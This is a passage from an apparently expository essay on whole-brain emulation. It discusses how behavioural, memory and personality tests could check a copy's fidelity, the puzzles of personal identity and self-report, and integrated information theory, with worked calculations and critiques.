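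Her team could still measure how much uncertainty remained by building a hundred versions of copy A and putting them in new situations. Each version would match the scan and the recordings but have different values for the unmeasured properties. Where the versions behaved alike, the unknown values would probably not matter much for her cognitive function, unless all the versions shared a mistake. Where they behaved differently, the team would need another recording to choose between them, as with Lappalainen's disagreeing networks, but the woman's neurons would no longer be there to record.

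## What do tests of behaviour, memory and personality add?

A destructive scan would leave no living brain to record, but researchers who had tested the woman beforehand could give her copy the same tests. Her family and employer would also judge the copy by its behaviour. But behaviour reflects neural activity less directly than any recording does, so a match in behaviour is even weaker evidence that the copy works by the same mechanism.

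The battery that Linssen and Koene propose includes most of what a neuropsychologist would test. The copy would find its way through mazes, rotate shapes in its mind, put pegs into a board, draw a complicated figure from memory and retell stories. In the N-back test, which requires working memory, it would watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matched the letter N places earlier. In the Stroop test, it would name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Some parts would be written specifically for the person who was copied, such as questions about particular memories and an aptitude test in their field of expertise.

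As with dyslexia, the aim is always to match the original, so if the woman played the piano badly, her copy should too. Piano playing also needs a body, and if the simulated body came with its own trained movements, as Eon's virtual fly did, the result might depend more on the body than on the brain.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed battery of tests, and that it isn't clear which tests are necessary, which overlap or what scores would be good enough. This is partly why they don't treat a pass as sufficient. They also expect uploading itself to change people's personality, needs and goals, and suggest giving the first tests immediately afterwards. That would help, but a faithful copy who has just learned that she is now software may still answer an anxiety questionnaire differently from the original, and nobody could check how the original would have reacted to the news.

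### How much one person's scores vary

Clinicians who monitor dementia have a similar problem with thresholds, because they must decide whether a patient's lower score is a real decline or chance. Murray, Vollmer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, explain the usual calculation. If SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population and r is the test's reliability, the typical error in one score is

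S_E = SD × √(1 − r)

and the typical difference between two sittings by the same unchanged person is √2 × S_E. For a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.9, S_E is 4.7 points and the typical difference is 6.7. In 95 percent of cases the two scores will be within 1.96 × 6.7, or about 13 points, of each other.

Suppose the woman scored 110 before the scan and her copy scores 100. By this standard, the gap is no evidence of infidelity, since her own scores would differ by at least 10 points about one time in seven if she took the test twice. But passing doesn't prove much. A copy that had really lost 10 points of ability would still score within the margin about two times in three. The gap between two strangers' scores would also fall within it 46 percent of the time, if scores follow a normal distribution.

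Researchers could narrow the margin by testing the copy a hundred times and averaging the results, restoring it from a backup before each test so that it has no memory of earlier attempts. The woman's own score would still come from one sitting, so the margin would shrink only to about 9 points.

The comparison has to allow for practice. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which people improved on seven of nine cognitive tests when they repeated them a week later. The copy should remember taking the test as the woman, so it should improve too. The simplest correction is to subtract the average improvement in healthy people from the copy's score. If the average improvement is 5 points and the copy scores 10 points lower than she did, its corrected shortfall is 15 points, and it fails.

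A battery of tests also produces false alarms. If a perfect copy takes 20 independent tests and has a 5 percent chance of failing each, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least one. Researchers could reduce that to about 5 percent by allowing a perfect copy only a 0.25 percent chance of failing each test, but the margin would then widen from 13 points to 20.

Even with such wide margins, a large battery of tests can tell people apart. A random stranger would pass any one test 66 percent of the time and, if the abilities tested were unrelated, would pass all 20 about once in 4,000 attempts. But people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so more strangers would pass all 20, especially those who resemble her.

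A reliability of 0.9 is optimistic for some of the tests on the list. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students the Stroop test twice, three weeks apart. How much the conflicting word slowed each student down had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. For a similar task, in which people respond to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, the figures were 0.40 and 0.57. A questionnaire about sensation seeking had a reliability of at least 0.87.

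Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters like tasks on which nearly everyone shows an effect of similar size, because the effect is then easy to reproduce, but that this similarity makes the tasks bad at distinguishing individuals. If a test has a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.6, the 95 percent margin grows to 26 points, and two strangers fall within it 78 percent of the time. A match on such a test would show that the copy works like a human being, but would be little evidence that it works like the woman in particular. Better design can partly fix this. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports modified versions of these tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each.

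### Surveys, choices and private memories

A system can match a person's questionnaire answers well without emulating their brain. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected survey answers and interviews of about two hours each from 1,052 American adults. They gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers and asked it to predict answers they had withheld.

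The model correctly predicted 72.8 percent of participants' answers on a large social survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 59.3 percent, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency. Its predictions of personality traits correlated with participants' actual scores at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest.

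Park and colleagues used no brain data. So if the woman's copy answers a personality questionnaire just as she did, that is weak evidence that it reproduces her brain. Copy B, which learned from recordings of her behaviour, should match her answers especially easily.

The participants also played economic games with money at stake, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. Their decisions were harder to predict, and the interviews and surveys didn't help. The model's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 when it was given only demographic facts and 0.21 for the participants' own retest. A person's characteristic choices may therefore be a better test of a copy than stated opinions, as long as interviews can't predict them.

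Private memories would make an even better test. Before the scan, the woman could write down things she remembers that no diary or recording contains, and seal the list. If researchers then asked ten questions, each with ten equally plausible answers, a system without her memories would get them all right by guessing once in ten billion attempts. Copy A could pass only if the scan had captured the memories, and copy B would probably fail unless her recorded brain activity had revealed them.

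In a memory test, the right answer is what the original person remembers, even if it is false. If she wrongly believes that her first bicycle was red, a copy that correctly calls it blue has made an error. Researchers would also need to ask about things she has forgotten, since a copy that recalled them would be a poor match.

Another approach is to let people who know her be the judges. In the preprint *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes scoring a copy by how badly a judge does at telling it from the original:

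score = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

If her sister reads pairs of replies, one from her and one from the copy, and identifies the copy 60 percent of the time, the copy scores 0.8. If her sister is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, it scores 1. The copy would score higher with a stranger as the judge, and a judge would learn less from a five-minute conversation than from living with the copy for six months. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges interacted with a candidate copy for weeks or months.

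Brunet also argues that a person's inconsistency limits how closely any copy can match her, much as the noise ceiling does for neural activity. Over long periods, it makes little sense to ask whether the copy did what she would have done on a given day. He would instead compare the range of responses each is likely to give in the same situation. This standard is sensible but demanding, because researchers would have to observe her in similar situations many times before the scan.

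### Two equally good copies

Whether these tests bear on personal identity depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which no test result can settle. On psychological accounts, a person continues to exist if enough of her memories and character do, so tests of private memories and characteristic choices are directly relevant. On accounts that tie a person to her living body, these tests are irrelevant, and a copy with perfect scores is a different person with memories of her life.

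Ordinary opinion suggests what relatives might notice, though it doesn't settle the matter either. Brunet cites five experiments in which people judged moral traits more essential to identity than memories. He also cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, in which the loss of moral traits contributed more than memory loss to carers' feeling that the patient had become someone else. A test battery built around memory and reasoning could miss a change in moral traits.

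Even if a psychological account is right, a match can't be enough. Copies A and C would both pass every test, so researchers would have to conclude that each is the woman. They can't both be her, since someone could delete A while C carried on a conversation. At least one conclusion is therefore false, although the evidence for both is the same.

One could avoid the contradiction by adding a rule that a copy is the original only if it has no equally good rival. Then whether A is the woman would depend on whether anyone has built C, perhaps in another country, which no examination of A could reveal. It also seems odd that deleting C could make A the woman.

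It may be more reasonable to say that survival doesn't require identity. A and C could each continue her life by having her memories, plans and affections, and that might be all she cares about. Survival in this sense can come in degrees and can involve more than one successor, so tests of memory and character would measure much of it. Whether she should care about it still has to be settled by argument.

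People who favour emulation disagree about whether deleting one branch of a copied person is permissible. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that some regard each branch as a distinct person from the moment of copying, so deleting one would kill somebody. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch could be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

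McKenzie and colleagues also surveyed people who work in biostasis, which means preserving people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people, of whom 22 replied, and asked them to imagine an emulation done as well as possible.

| Would emulation be revival and allow continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
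| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 |

73 percent of respondents at least leaned towards yes and 23 percent towards no. The sample was small and probably overrepresents optimists, because McKenzie and colleagues recruited it through a biostasis conference and their own contacts. They concede that they should have separated "mostly" from "fully". The question also combines identity with consciousness, so someone who expects the copy to feel nothing would answer no, as would someone who expects it to be conscious but a new person.

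Philosophers are more evenly divided about a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and creates a duplicate elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1 percent thought the person dies and 35.2 percent thought the person survives.

### Asking the copy

One biostasis practitioner observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic about it, while one of a doubter would be unhappy to find itself running on a computer. An emulation's opinion about whether it is really the original person would therefore mostly reflect what that person believed before the scan.

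Its reports of experience have the same weakness, although in people such reports are the best evidence available. Human reports are imperfect, since a paralysed patient may be conscious but unable to say so, and a sleeper may forget a dream. But they change with a person's condition in ways that make sense. People describe the pain of a broken arm and stop describing anything under a general anaesthetic. Each of us also knows from our own case that such a report can describe a real experience, and other people have the same kind of brain as we do.

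We don't have that last support for a copy, because its hardware is unlike anything we know from our own case to be conscious, and whether that difference matters is in dispute. The copy's own claim to be conscious can't settle the question, because a faithful copy would make it with or without experiences. Linssen and Koene's battery includes tests from consciousness research, such as whether the subject understands what is happening in a film clip, but these also test function, so a faithful copy would pass them without experiences too.

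Defenders of self-report can fairly object to dismissing the copy's report simply because its origin is known. Neurons produce the woman's own "yes", and nobody thinks this makes it worthless. If a complete account of the mechanism discredits the copy's report, it ought to discredit hers too. But the two reports aren't equally good, because our confidence in hers also rests on her being the same kind of creature as us. Extending that confidence to the copy requires assuming functionalism.

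The defender can also distinguish copy A from copy B, which learned her claims to be conscious from recordings. A's builders copied her neurons and synapses without training it on her words, and it still spoke of experience. So whatever in the organisation of her brain leads her to speak of experience is also present in A. This is an advantage over B, and it would be good evidence that A is conscious if consciousness depended only on that organisation. But A's reports of experience don't show that consciousness depends only on that organisation.

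Self-report is more useful for finding out what a copy feels, assuming it feels anything. If A is conscious in the way the woman was, its complaint of a headache is about as trustworthy as one of hers. An operator who hears the complaint has good reason to look for the cause and remove it, even without knowing whether A is in pain.

Reports can also expose a faulty copy. If A said that colours had faded since the scan, and its cameras were working properly, its visual processing would probably differ from hers. A copy that matched her functionally would not notice any fading, whether or not it experienced colour.

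## What does integrated information measure, and can it be computed for a brain?

A faithful brain emulation would report experiences whether or not it had any, so a proxy for its consciousness needs evidence other than its behaviour. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing since 2004, offers a candidate. IIT identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible causal power over itself and gives a formula for its amount. The formula depends on what the system's parts would do in every possible state, not only on what they are doing now.

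### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi's team starts from experience, not from the brain or behaviour. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), the current version of the theory, begins with the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. It then lists five properties that it takes to be true of every conceivable experience, and matches each with a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

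| Every experience is ... | So the physical system must ... |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic: it exists for the one who has it | Have causal power over itself |
| Specific: it is this experience and not another | Single out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Unitary: it is a whole | Do so as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
| Definite: it has borders | Consist of one definite set of units |
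| Structured: it contains distinctions and relations | Contain subsets with overlapping causes and effects of their own |

In the third row, "a whole" means that an experience is unified. For example, someone who wakes up and sees a bed against a white wall has one experience of the scene, not separate experiences of its left and right halves.

The step from the left column to the right is what Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. A reader could agree that experience is unified but doubt that its physical basis must be irreducible in the way the theory requires. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) considers it fairly uncontroversial that a conscious system must be integrated, but bold to claim that integration is also enough for consciousness.

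### Finding the conscious system

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities, which lists the probability of each possible next state for every state the system could be in. Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other at every step. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B on at the next step with probability 1. To fill in the table, researchers have to put the system into each of its four states and see what follows. Watching it run isn't enough, because correlations between units don't establish which unit affects which.

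Researchers then choose a candidate set of units and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state. For the candidate's current state s and each possible next state e, they calculate the intrinsic effect information,

ii = p(e | s) × log₂( p(e | s) / p(e) )

where p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e over all starting states, counted equally. The logarithm measures how much being in s raises the probability of e. The factor in front of it lowers the score if s could also lead to other states, so noisy systems do worse. For the pair that copy each other, p(e | s) is 1 for the state that actually follows and p(e) is 1/4, which gives log₂ 4 = 2. The unit is the "ibit", for intrinsic bit.

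The next state with the highest score is the system's effect. Researchers find its cause similarly, by comparing how strongly each possible previous state would have raised the probability of the present one. For this pair, the cause also scores 2.

To test whether the candidate is really one system, they divide it into parts and replace the signals that cross the division with random noise. The loss on the effect side is

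φ = p(e | s) × log₂( p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) )

where p_cut is the probability of the same effect after the cut. If noise replaces both connections between A and B, each unit's next value is a coin flip. The probability of the right next state falls from 1 to 1/4, and the loss is 2 ibits. A cut can also block signals in one direction only. This matters because a part that influences the rest but is never influenced by it doesn't count as belonging to the system. A network whose signals only flow forward therefore scores 0, since blocking the non-existent backward signals changes nothing.

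The theory uses the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. Without that adjustment, the search would tend to pick cuts that split off a single unit. Between A and B, blocking one direction loses 1 ibit for one connection, and blocking both loses 2 ibits for two. These cuts tie at 1 ibit per connection, and the rule for such ties is to take the larger loss. The system integrated information, φₛ, is the lower of the results for cause and effect, which for this pair is 2 ibits.

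Many overlapping sets of units can have a φₛ above zero. According to IIT, only the set with the highest value is conscious, which rules out every set that shares units with it. In one three-unit example, a pair has a φₛ of 0.17, one member of the pair has 0.06 by itself, and all three units together have 0.13, so IIT counts the pair as conscious but not the trio.

The search also has to cover units of different sizes, from molecules to whole brain regions, and different time steps. Sandberg and Bostrom let engineers choose an emulation's level of detail, but in IIT the right level is whichever gives the highest φₛ.

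### System integration and structure

φₛ determines which units form a conscious system, but not how conscious the system is. For that, researchers "unfold" the system by examining every subset of its units. A subset that has an irreducible cause and effect within the system, consistent with those of the system as a whole, forms a "distinction". Distinctions whose causes or effects involve the same units in the same states are linked by "relations". Each distinction and each relation has its own integrated information, and their sum is capital Phi, Φ, the amount of consciousness. The full pattern of distinctions and relations is supposed to be what the experience is like.

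A system can have a respectable φₛ and a small Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units in which each copies the one before it, correctly about 98 percent of the time. Its φₛ is 1.74 ibits. It has only six distinctions, one for each unit, worth 0.956 ibits apiece. Relations arise where one unit affects another that is also the cause of a third. For example, A affects B, and B is the cause of C, so the distinctions of A and C overlap at B if A and C are in the same state. With one unit on and five off, four of the six possible overlaps occur, and each adds 0.478 ibits. The total is

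Φ = 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478 ≈ 7.65 ibits

Another six-unit network, a lattice with many cross-connections of different strengths, has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations. Its Φ is 6,747 ibits, nearly 900 times that of the ring.

Two systems with the same Φ could still have very different structures. To show that the woman's copy had the same experiences as she did, and not just the same amount of experience, IIT's supporters would need to show that the two structures match.

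Φ also depends on whether inactive units can turn on. In a network of five units, Φ is 10.79 when the fifth unit is on and somewhat higher when it is off but still able to respond. Disabling the fifth unit so that it can never turn on lowers Φ to 3.31. Every unit is in the same state as when the fifth was merely off, so a snapshot of the network's activity could not reveal the difference.

Values of Φ from different versions of the theory are not comparable, because Tononi's team has changed the measure of information and how the sum is calculated. Some changes address problems critics found. *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) examines ties in version 3.0, where several structures could qualify equally, so the theory did not determine which experience the system had. Version 4.0 has rules for breaking ties, such as choosing the option that gives the highest Φ.

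### Two units and the simplest approximation

Researchers who want a number for real data usually calculate something much simpler. The simplest candidate is the whole-minus-sum measure, which derives from a 2008 version of IIT. It is not IIT 4.0's measure, and it yields no structure of distinctions and relations. For two units it is

I(X₀; X₁) − I(A₀; A₁) − I(B₀; B₁)

where X is the whole system, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark two successive moments, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is thus the information that the whole system's state carries about its next state, minus what each part's state carries about its own next state.

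| Two units, each on or off | Whole | A alone | B alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other; all four starting states equally likely | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself; all four starting states equally likely | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each copies itself; both always hold the same value | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The results in the top two rows make sense. When the units copy each other, A's state gives no information about A's next state, so all the information comes from the pair as a whole. When each unit copies itself, the pair gives no information beyond what the two units give separately.

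In the bottom row, the units still copy themselves, but both are on or both are off, with equal probability. The whole pair now holds only one bit, which each unit also holds, so the formula subtracts the same bit twice and gives a negative score. A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. The mechanism is the same as in the row above, so the score changed only because the units started in different states.

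This error cannot occur if researchers start the system in every state equally often, because the units' starting values are then independent. Nobody can do that with a brain, so researchers have to use the states it actually visits. Neurons are often correlated in those states, so the error appears in the data for which researchers need the approximation. IIT 4.0 gives the pair a φₛ of 0 in both of the lower rows because it starts from interventions rather than observed states.

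Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, note that a negative value makes sense if one reads the measure as synergy minus redundancy, where redundancy is information that the parts share. But it can't be read as an amount of integration. Another measure, integrated stochastic interaction, corrects the error by adding back the information that the parts share at a single moment. The bottom row then scores −1 + 1 = 0. However, the correction creates a new error, because two units that both copy the same coin flip at every step score 1 bit, although neither influences the other.

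### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a brain

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each is either firing or silent, the nervous system has 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. To fill in the table of transition probabilities by experiment, researchers would have to put the worm's nervous system into each of these states. A detailed model would remove this obstacle, because its equations give the probability of any transition.

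It would not help with the search for the least damaging cut. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n units into two groups, so for 302 neurons there are

2³⁰¹ − 1 ≈ 4 × 10⁹⁰

A computer that tested a billion billion divisions a second would need about 10⁶⁵ years. For a human brain, the number of divisions has about 26 billion digits.

Even this is only a small part of the calculation. IIT 4.0 also allows divisions into more than two parts and cuts that block signals in one direction. Researchers would have to repeat the search for every candidate set of neurons, every size of unit and every time step. For the set with the highest integrated information, they would then have to examine every subset to find the distinctions, with a separate search over cuts for each subset. A system of n units can have up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations, but researchers would not have to evaluate them one by one,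 because a formula gives the sum of their integrated information directly from the distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

Considering only some kinds of division shortens the search, but not by enough for large networks. Eight units can be divided into two or more parts in 4,139 ways, into exactly two parts in 127 ways, and into two equal halves in 35 ways. For 302 neurons, there are still about 2 × 10⁸⁹ ways to make equal halves. A more promising approach is to test only a small number of likely cuts. Mediano and colleagues describe work by Toker and Sommer, who chose these cuts using methods for finding clusters in networks. They could handle networks of hundreds of nodes, but the method doesn't guarantee that the best cut is among those tested.

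Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) tried to put limits on Φ without calculating it. *Upper bounds for integrated information* derives the maximum integrated information of a single distinction and shows that overlapping subsets of units can't all reach their maximum at once. They hope eventually to estimate Φ from simple features of a network, such as how densely connected and how symmetrical it is. A low upper bound could show that a system's Φ is low, but a high one is less informative because Φ may be far below it.

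### Substitutes that disagree

Tegmark classifies alternatives to an exact calculation by how they approximate a system as two separate parts (five options), which probability distributions they compare (twelve) and how they measure the difference between those distributions (seven). That makes 420 combinations. When he required a few attractive properties, such as never being negative and being zero for two systems that don't interact, only a handful remained, and some of those were identical.

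Mediano and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They simulated small networks in which each node's next value is a weighted sum of the nodes' current values plus random noise, and calculated six measures for each network. A good measure should be high when the parts of a network behave differently from one another but still interact strongly. To make the comparison fair, they always divided the networks into equal halves.

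| Measure | What it captures | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minus sum | Information lost when the system is split | Erratic, and sometimes negative |
| Integrated stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained when the system is split | Mostly followed correlations in the noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the future that no part provides alone | Reflected both interaction and difference |
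| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost when a decoder ignores links between parts | Reflected both interaction and difference |
| Geometric | Distance from the closest model without links between parts | Mostly followed the strength of the connections |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of parts | Reflected both interaction and difference |

The measures gave different results even for two nodes. As the noise entering the two nodes became more similar, with the connections held fixed, the geometric measure stayed the same, stochastic interaction grew without limit, and the whole-minus-sum measure fell below zero. The other three fell to zero.

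No two measures agreed consistently across all the tests, although their results looked more consistent for networks of eight nodes. The researchers ranked six such networks, including a fully connected network and several rings. All six measures put the fully connected network last. Four put a one-way ring first, and the other two put it second. Some pairs of measures produced identical rankings. Stochastic interaction and causal density were one such pair, but they had responded in opposite ways to correlated noise.

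The rankings also changed with the overall strength of the connections. The one-way ring had the highest whole-minus-sum value when the connections were strong, but when they were weaker, it scored lower than two networks that earlier researchers had designed to score well on that measure.

Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on integrated synergy, decoder-based information and causal density. These three may well prove useful for measuring how complex a network's activity is, but it is much less clear that they approximate Φ. They are more like φₛ, since they measure what is lost in a division and none of them unfolds a structure. In IIT 4.0, φₛ and Φ differ greatly, as the ring with a Φ of 7.65 and the lattice with a Φ of 6,747 show. The three measures also describe the states a system visits rather than what its mechanism could do, which is why Mediano and colleagues advise caution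 about treating such measures as versions of IIT's own.

A more basic weakness of these measures for judging an emulation is that they use only activity. They must give the same result whenever the woman's recordings and her copy's have the same statistics, so they add nothing to the evidence from neural activity. IIT attracts interest as a test of consciousness because it depends on causal mechanisms that activity may not reveal, but the practical substitutes don't measure those mechanisms.

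### Simple networks with enormous Φ

Even if Φ could be calculated for any system, the best-known objection to relying on it would remain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, a 2014 blog post, that very simple systems can have enormous amounts of integrated information.

One of his examples is the expander graph, a network with relatively few connections, arranged so that any division into two large groups cuts many of them. As long as the units work reliably, even the least damaging cut does more damage as the network grows, so its integrated information has no upper limit. An engineer could build such a network from simple logic gates, and a large enough one would have more integrated information than a human brain even if it did not see, remember, plan or do anything else people associate with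 a mind.

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi noted that the calculations had not used the latest version of the theory, but did not base his defence on that. He accepted that such simple networks would be conscious, and added a simpler example, an ordinary square grid of logic gates. Cutting a 10,000-unit grid in half severs about 100 connections, and cutting a million-unit grid in half severs about 1,000, so a grid's integrated information also grows with its size, though more slowly than an expander's. Version 4.0 of the theory still has this problem. Among its six-unit examples, a lattice has the highest Φ, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect "hyper-astronomical" values for large, densely connected lattices.

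Tononi's position fits his team's account of human consciousness. The team believes that consciousness in humans depends mainly on areas at the back of the cortex, where neurons form grid-like networks, and that the structure of these grids explains why space feels extended. If that explanation is right, it is natural to expect a grid to have a simple kind of experience. Our intuitions about systems so unlike us may also be unreliable.

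Aaronson replied in a further post, *Integrated Information Theory*, that Tononi was using intuition selectively. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, and Tononi counts it in the theory's favour that the cerebellum should have a low Φ. But he dismisses the equally strong intuition that a grid feels nothing.

The example of the cerebellum rests on more than intuition, since people born without one are still conscious. But their cases don't show that a cerebellum has no experience of its own, because it couldn't report any. That conclusion requires assuming that a system is probably not conscious if it adds nothing to a person's reported experience and shows no other sign of a mind. By that standard, a grid of logic gates probably isn't conscious either. Aaronson's charge of inconsistency therefore seems largely right,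 although it doesn't prove that the grid is unconscious.

Accepting that the grid is conscious also makes it harder to say what aspect of experience Φ measures. The philosopher Adam Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that a grid with ten times a brain's Φ would have ten times the brain's "amount" of consciousness. People can compare a faint pain with a severe one, or a dim room with a bright one, but it is hard to say in what respect the grid's experience would be ten times greater than theirs.

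A high Φ would therefore be weak evidence that the copy is good. If Aaronson is right, a system can have a very high Φ and no experience. If Tononi is right, the copy would have experiences, but so would a grid that shares none of the woman's memories, so a high Φ could not show that the copy's experiences were like hers.

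## Would an emulation have the same integrated information as the brain it copies?

Researchers could calculate two values of Φ for copy A. Simulated Φ is the value for the network that the software describes, calculated as if the software neurons were physical things acting on one another. Physical Φ is the value for the machine that runs the software.

The simulated Φ should match the woman's if the copy is accurate. The calculation uses only a system's current state and its table of transition probabilities, and the builders gave each of A's neurons the same connections and rules as its counterpart in her brain. If they did so accurately, the two tables are the same. A match would therefore result from the copy's accuracy and add no new evidence for it. Nobody could check the match against her brain either, because calculating Φ for a whole brain takes far more computation than any computer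 can do.

According to IIT, only the physical Φ counts. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, call the simulated value "virtual". They argue that simulating a conscious brain doesn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't make it bend space-time around itself. The comparison is of limited help because some things do survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, gives real sums. IIT's supporters and functionalists disagree about whether consciousness is more like gravity or more like arithmetic.

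### Three ways to count coins

Albantakis and colleagues use an imaginary tollbooth to illustrate how systems with the same function can differ in Φ. The tollbooth opens its gate after eight coins, and any of three networks could control it. Each network has three units that are either on or off, so it has eight possible states, one for each step of the count. A coin moves the network to its next state, and without a coin its state stays the same. A driver could not tell the three networks apart. Their internal states also correspond one to one, but their units are wired differently, so the pattern of on and off units that stands for "five coins so far" differs between them.

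| Network | φₛ of all three units together | Φ | What IIT counts as conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits | All three units as one system, with six distinctions |
| Second | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits | All three units as one system, with fewer distinctions |
| Third | 0 | None for the whole | Two smaller systems with low Φ |

An ibit differs from an ordinary bit because the formula multiplies the logarithm by a probability. If a system's state raises the probability of an effect from 1/2 to 1, it scores 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Raising the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 also doubles it, but scores only 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits. Because Φ sums such scores, it can exceed what a system can store. Three on/off units can store only 3 bits, yet one of these networks has a Φ of 21.01 ibits.

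The third network scores 0 as a whole because one unit influences the other two but they don't influence it. An ordinary binary counter also has this one-way influence. Its ones digit affects the other digits but flips with every coin regardless of their values.

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, each of these networks emulates the other two, because all three follow the same rule once their states are relabelled one-to-one. Emulation in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee even the same simulated Φ. Copy A meets a stricter condition, because its builders matched it to the woman's brain neuron by neuron, not just state by state. An experimenter could also tell the three tollbooth networks apart by switching a single unit, which would affect the other units differently in each network.

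### What a digital computer would score

Tononi and Koch have not calculated the Φ of a real computer. They "suspect" that a computer would break down into many tiny systems of low Φ, each running at the speed of the computer's clock, because each component of a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. The average neuron in a human brain has somewhere between 1,200 and 12,000 synapses, while a typical logic gate has a handful of inputs. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, add that engineers build computers from separate modules, whereas the cortex is densely interconnected. They expect the same result whatever program the computer runs.

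A small number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, though. Tononi told Aaronson that a large square grid of logic gates would be conscious, even though each gate connects only to its neighbours. The physical Φ of a processor must therefore depend on its overall layout, including how many connections run in both directions and how much the least damaging cut would sever. The prediction that computers score low is plausible, but it comes from judging their general design rather than from a calculation.

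Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a 2024 study by Findlay and colleagues of a simple stored-program computer, the common type that keeps its instructions in memory. The computer simulated another system of on/off units and was fully functionally equivalent to it, but according to IIT it did not have the same experience. This supports Tononi and Koch's expectation for one simple design, but extending the result to a supercomputer requires further argument.

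IIT allows the units of a conscious system to be large. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) accepts groups of components that change over longer periods, but only if each group is itself maximally irreducible. Such groups are hard to find in an ordinary computer, so copy A's neurons may not reappear at this larger scale. The number that represents a neuron's voltage sits in memory until a processor fetches it, updates it and writes it back. The processor then does the same for the next neuron, so no separate piece of hardware behaves like one neuron. Tononi and Koch give the extreme example of a machine with a single moving head that reads and writes symbols on a very long tape. This machine can run any program, including a brain simulation, but all the causal power would lie in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time.

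Copy C has better prospects. Tononi and Koch see no reason why brain-like hardware that doesn't rely on software could not one day approximate human consciousness. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met IIT's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. IIT therefore does not limit consciousness to living tissue.

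To meet those requirements, C's builders would have to give every neuron its own physical component and connect the components directly, with feedback wherever the brain has it. Silent components would have to remain able to fire, because disabled ones contribute nothing. Even SpiNNaker, which was built for spiking neural networks, runs its neurons as software, so it resembles A more than C in this respect.

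Even C's wiring would not guarantee the right result, because under IIT, only the set of units with the highest φₛ among overlapping sets is conscious. If the transistors inside one artificial neuron formed a more integrated system than the network did, that neuron would be a small conscious system under IIT and could not be part of a larger one. If this were true of every artificial neuron, C would not have an experience like the woman's, even if it followed her connectome perfectly.

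If C's builders avoided this problem, A and C would behave identically and have the same simulated Φ. But IIT would probably imply that C is conscious in much the way she was and that A is hardly conscious.

### Moving a person into a computer

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, challenges this verdict with a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers popularized. Tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time. In Shanahan's version, the robots send each replaced neuron's inputs to an external computer, which works out how the neuron would have responded. The robots then pass that response to the remaining neurons. The connections between replaced neurons also move into the computer, until the whole brain runs as software.

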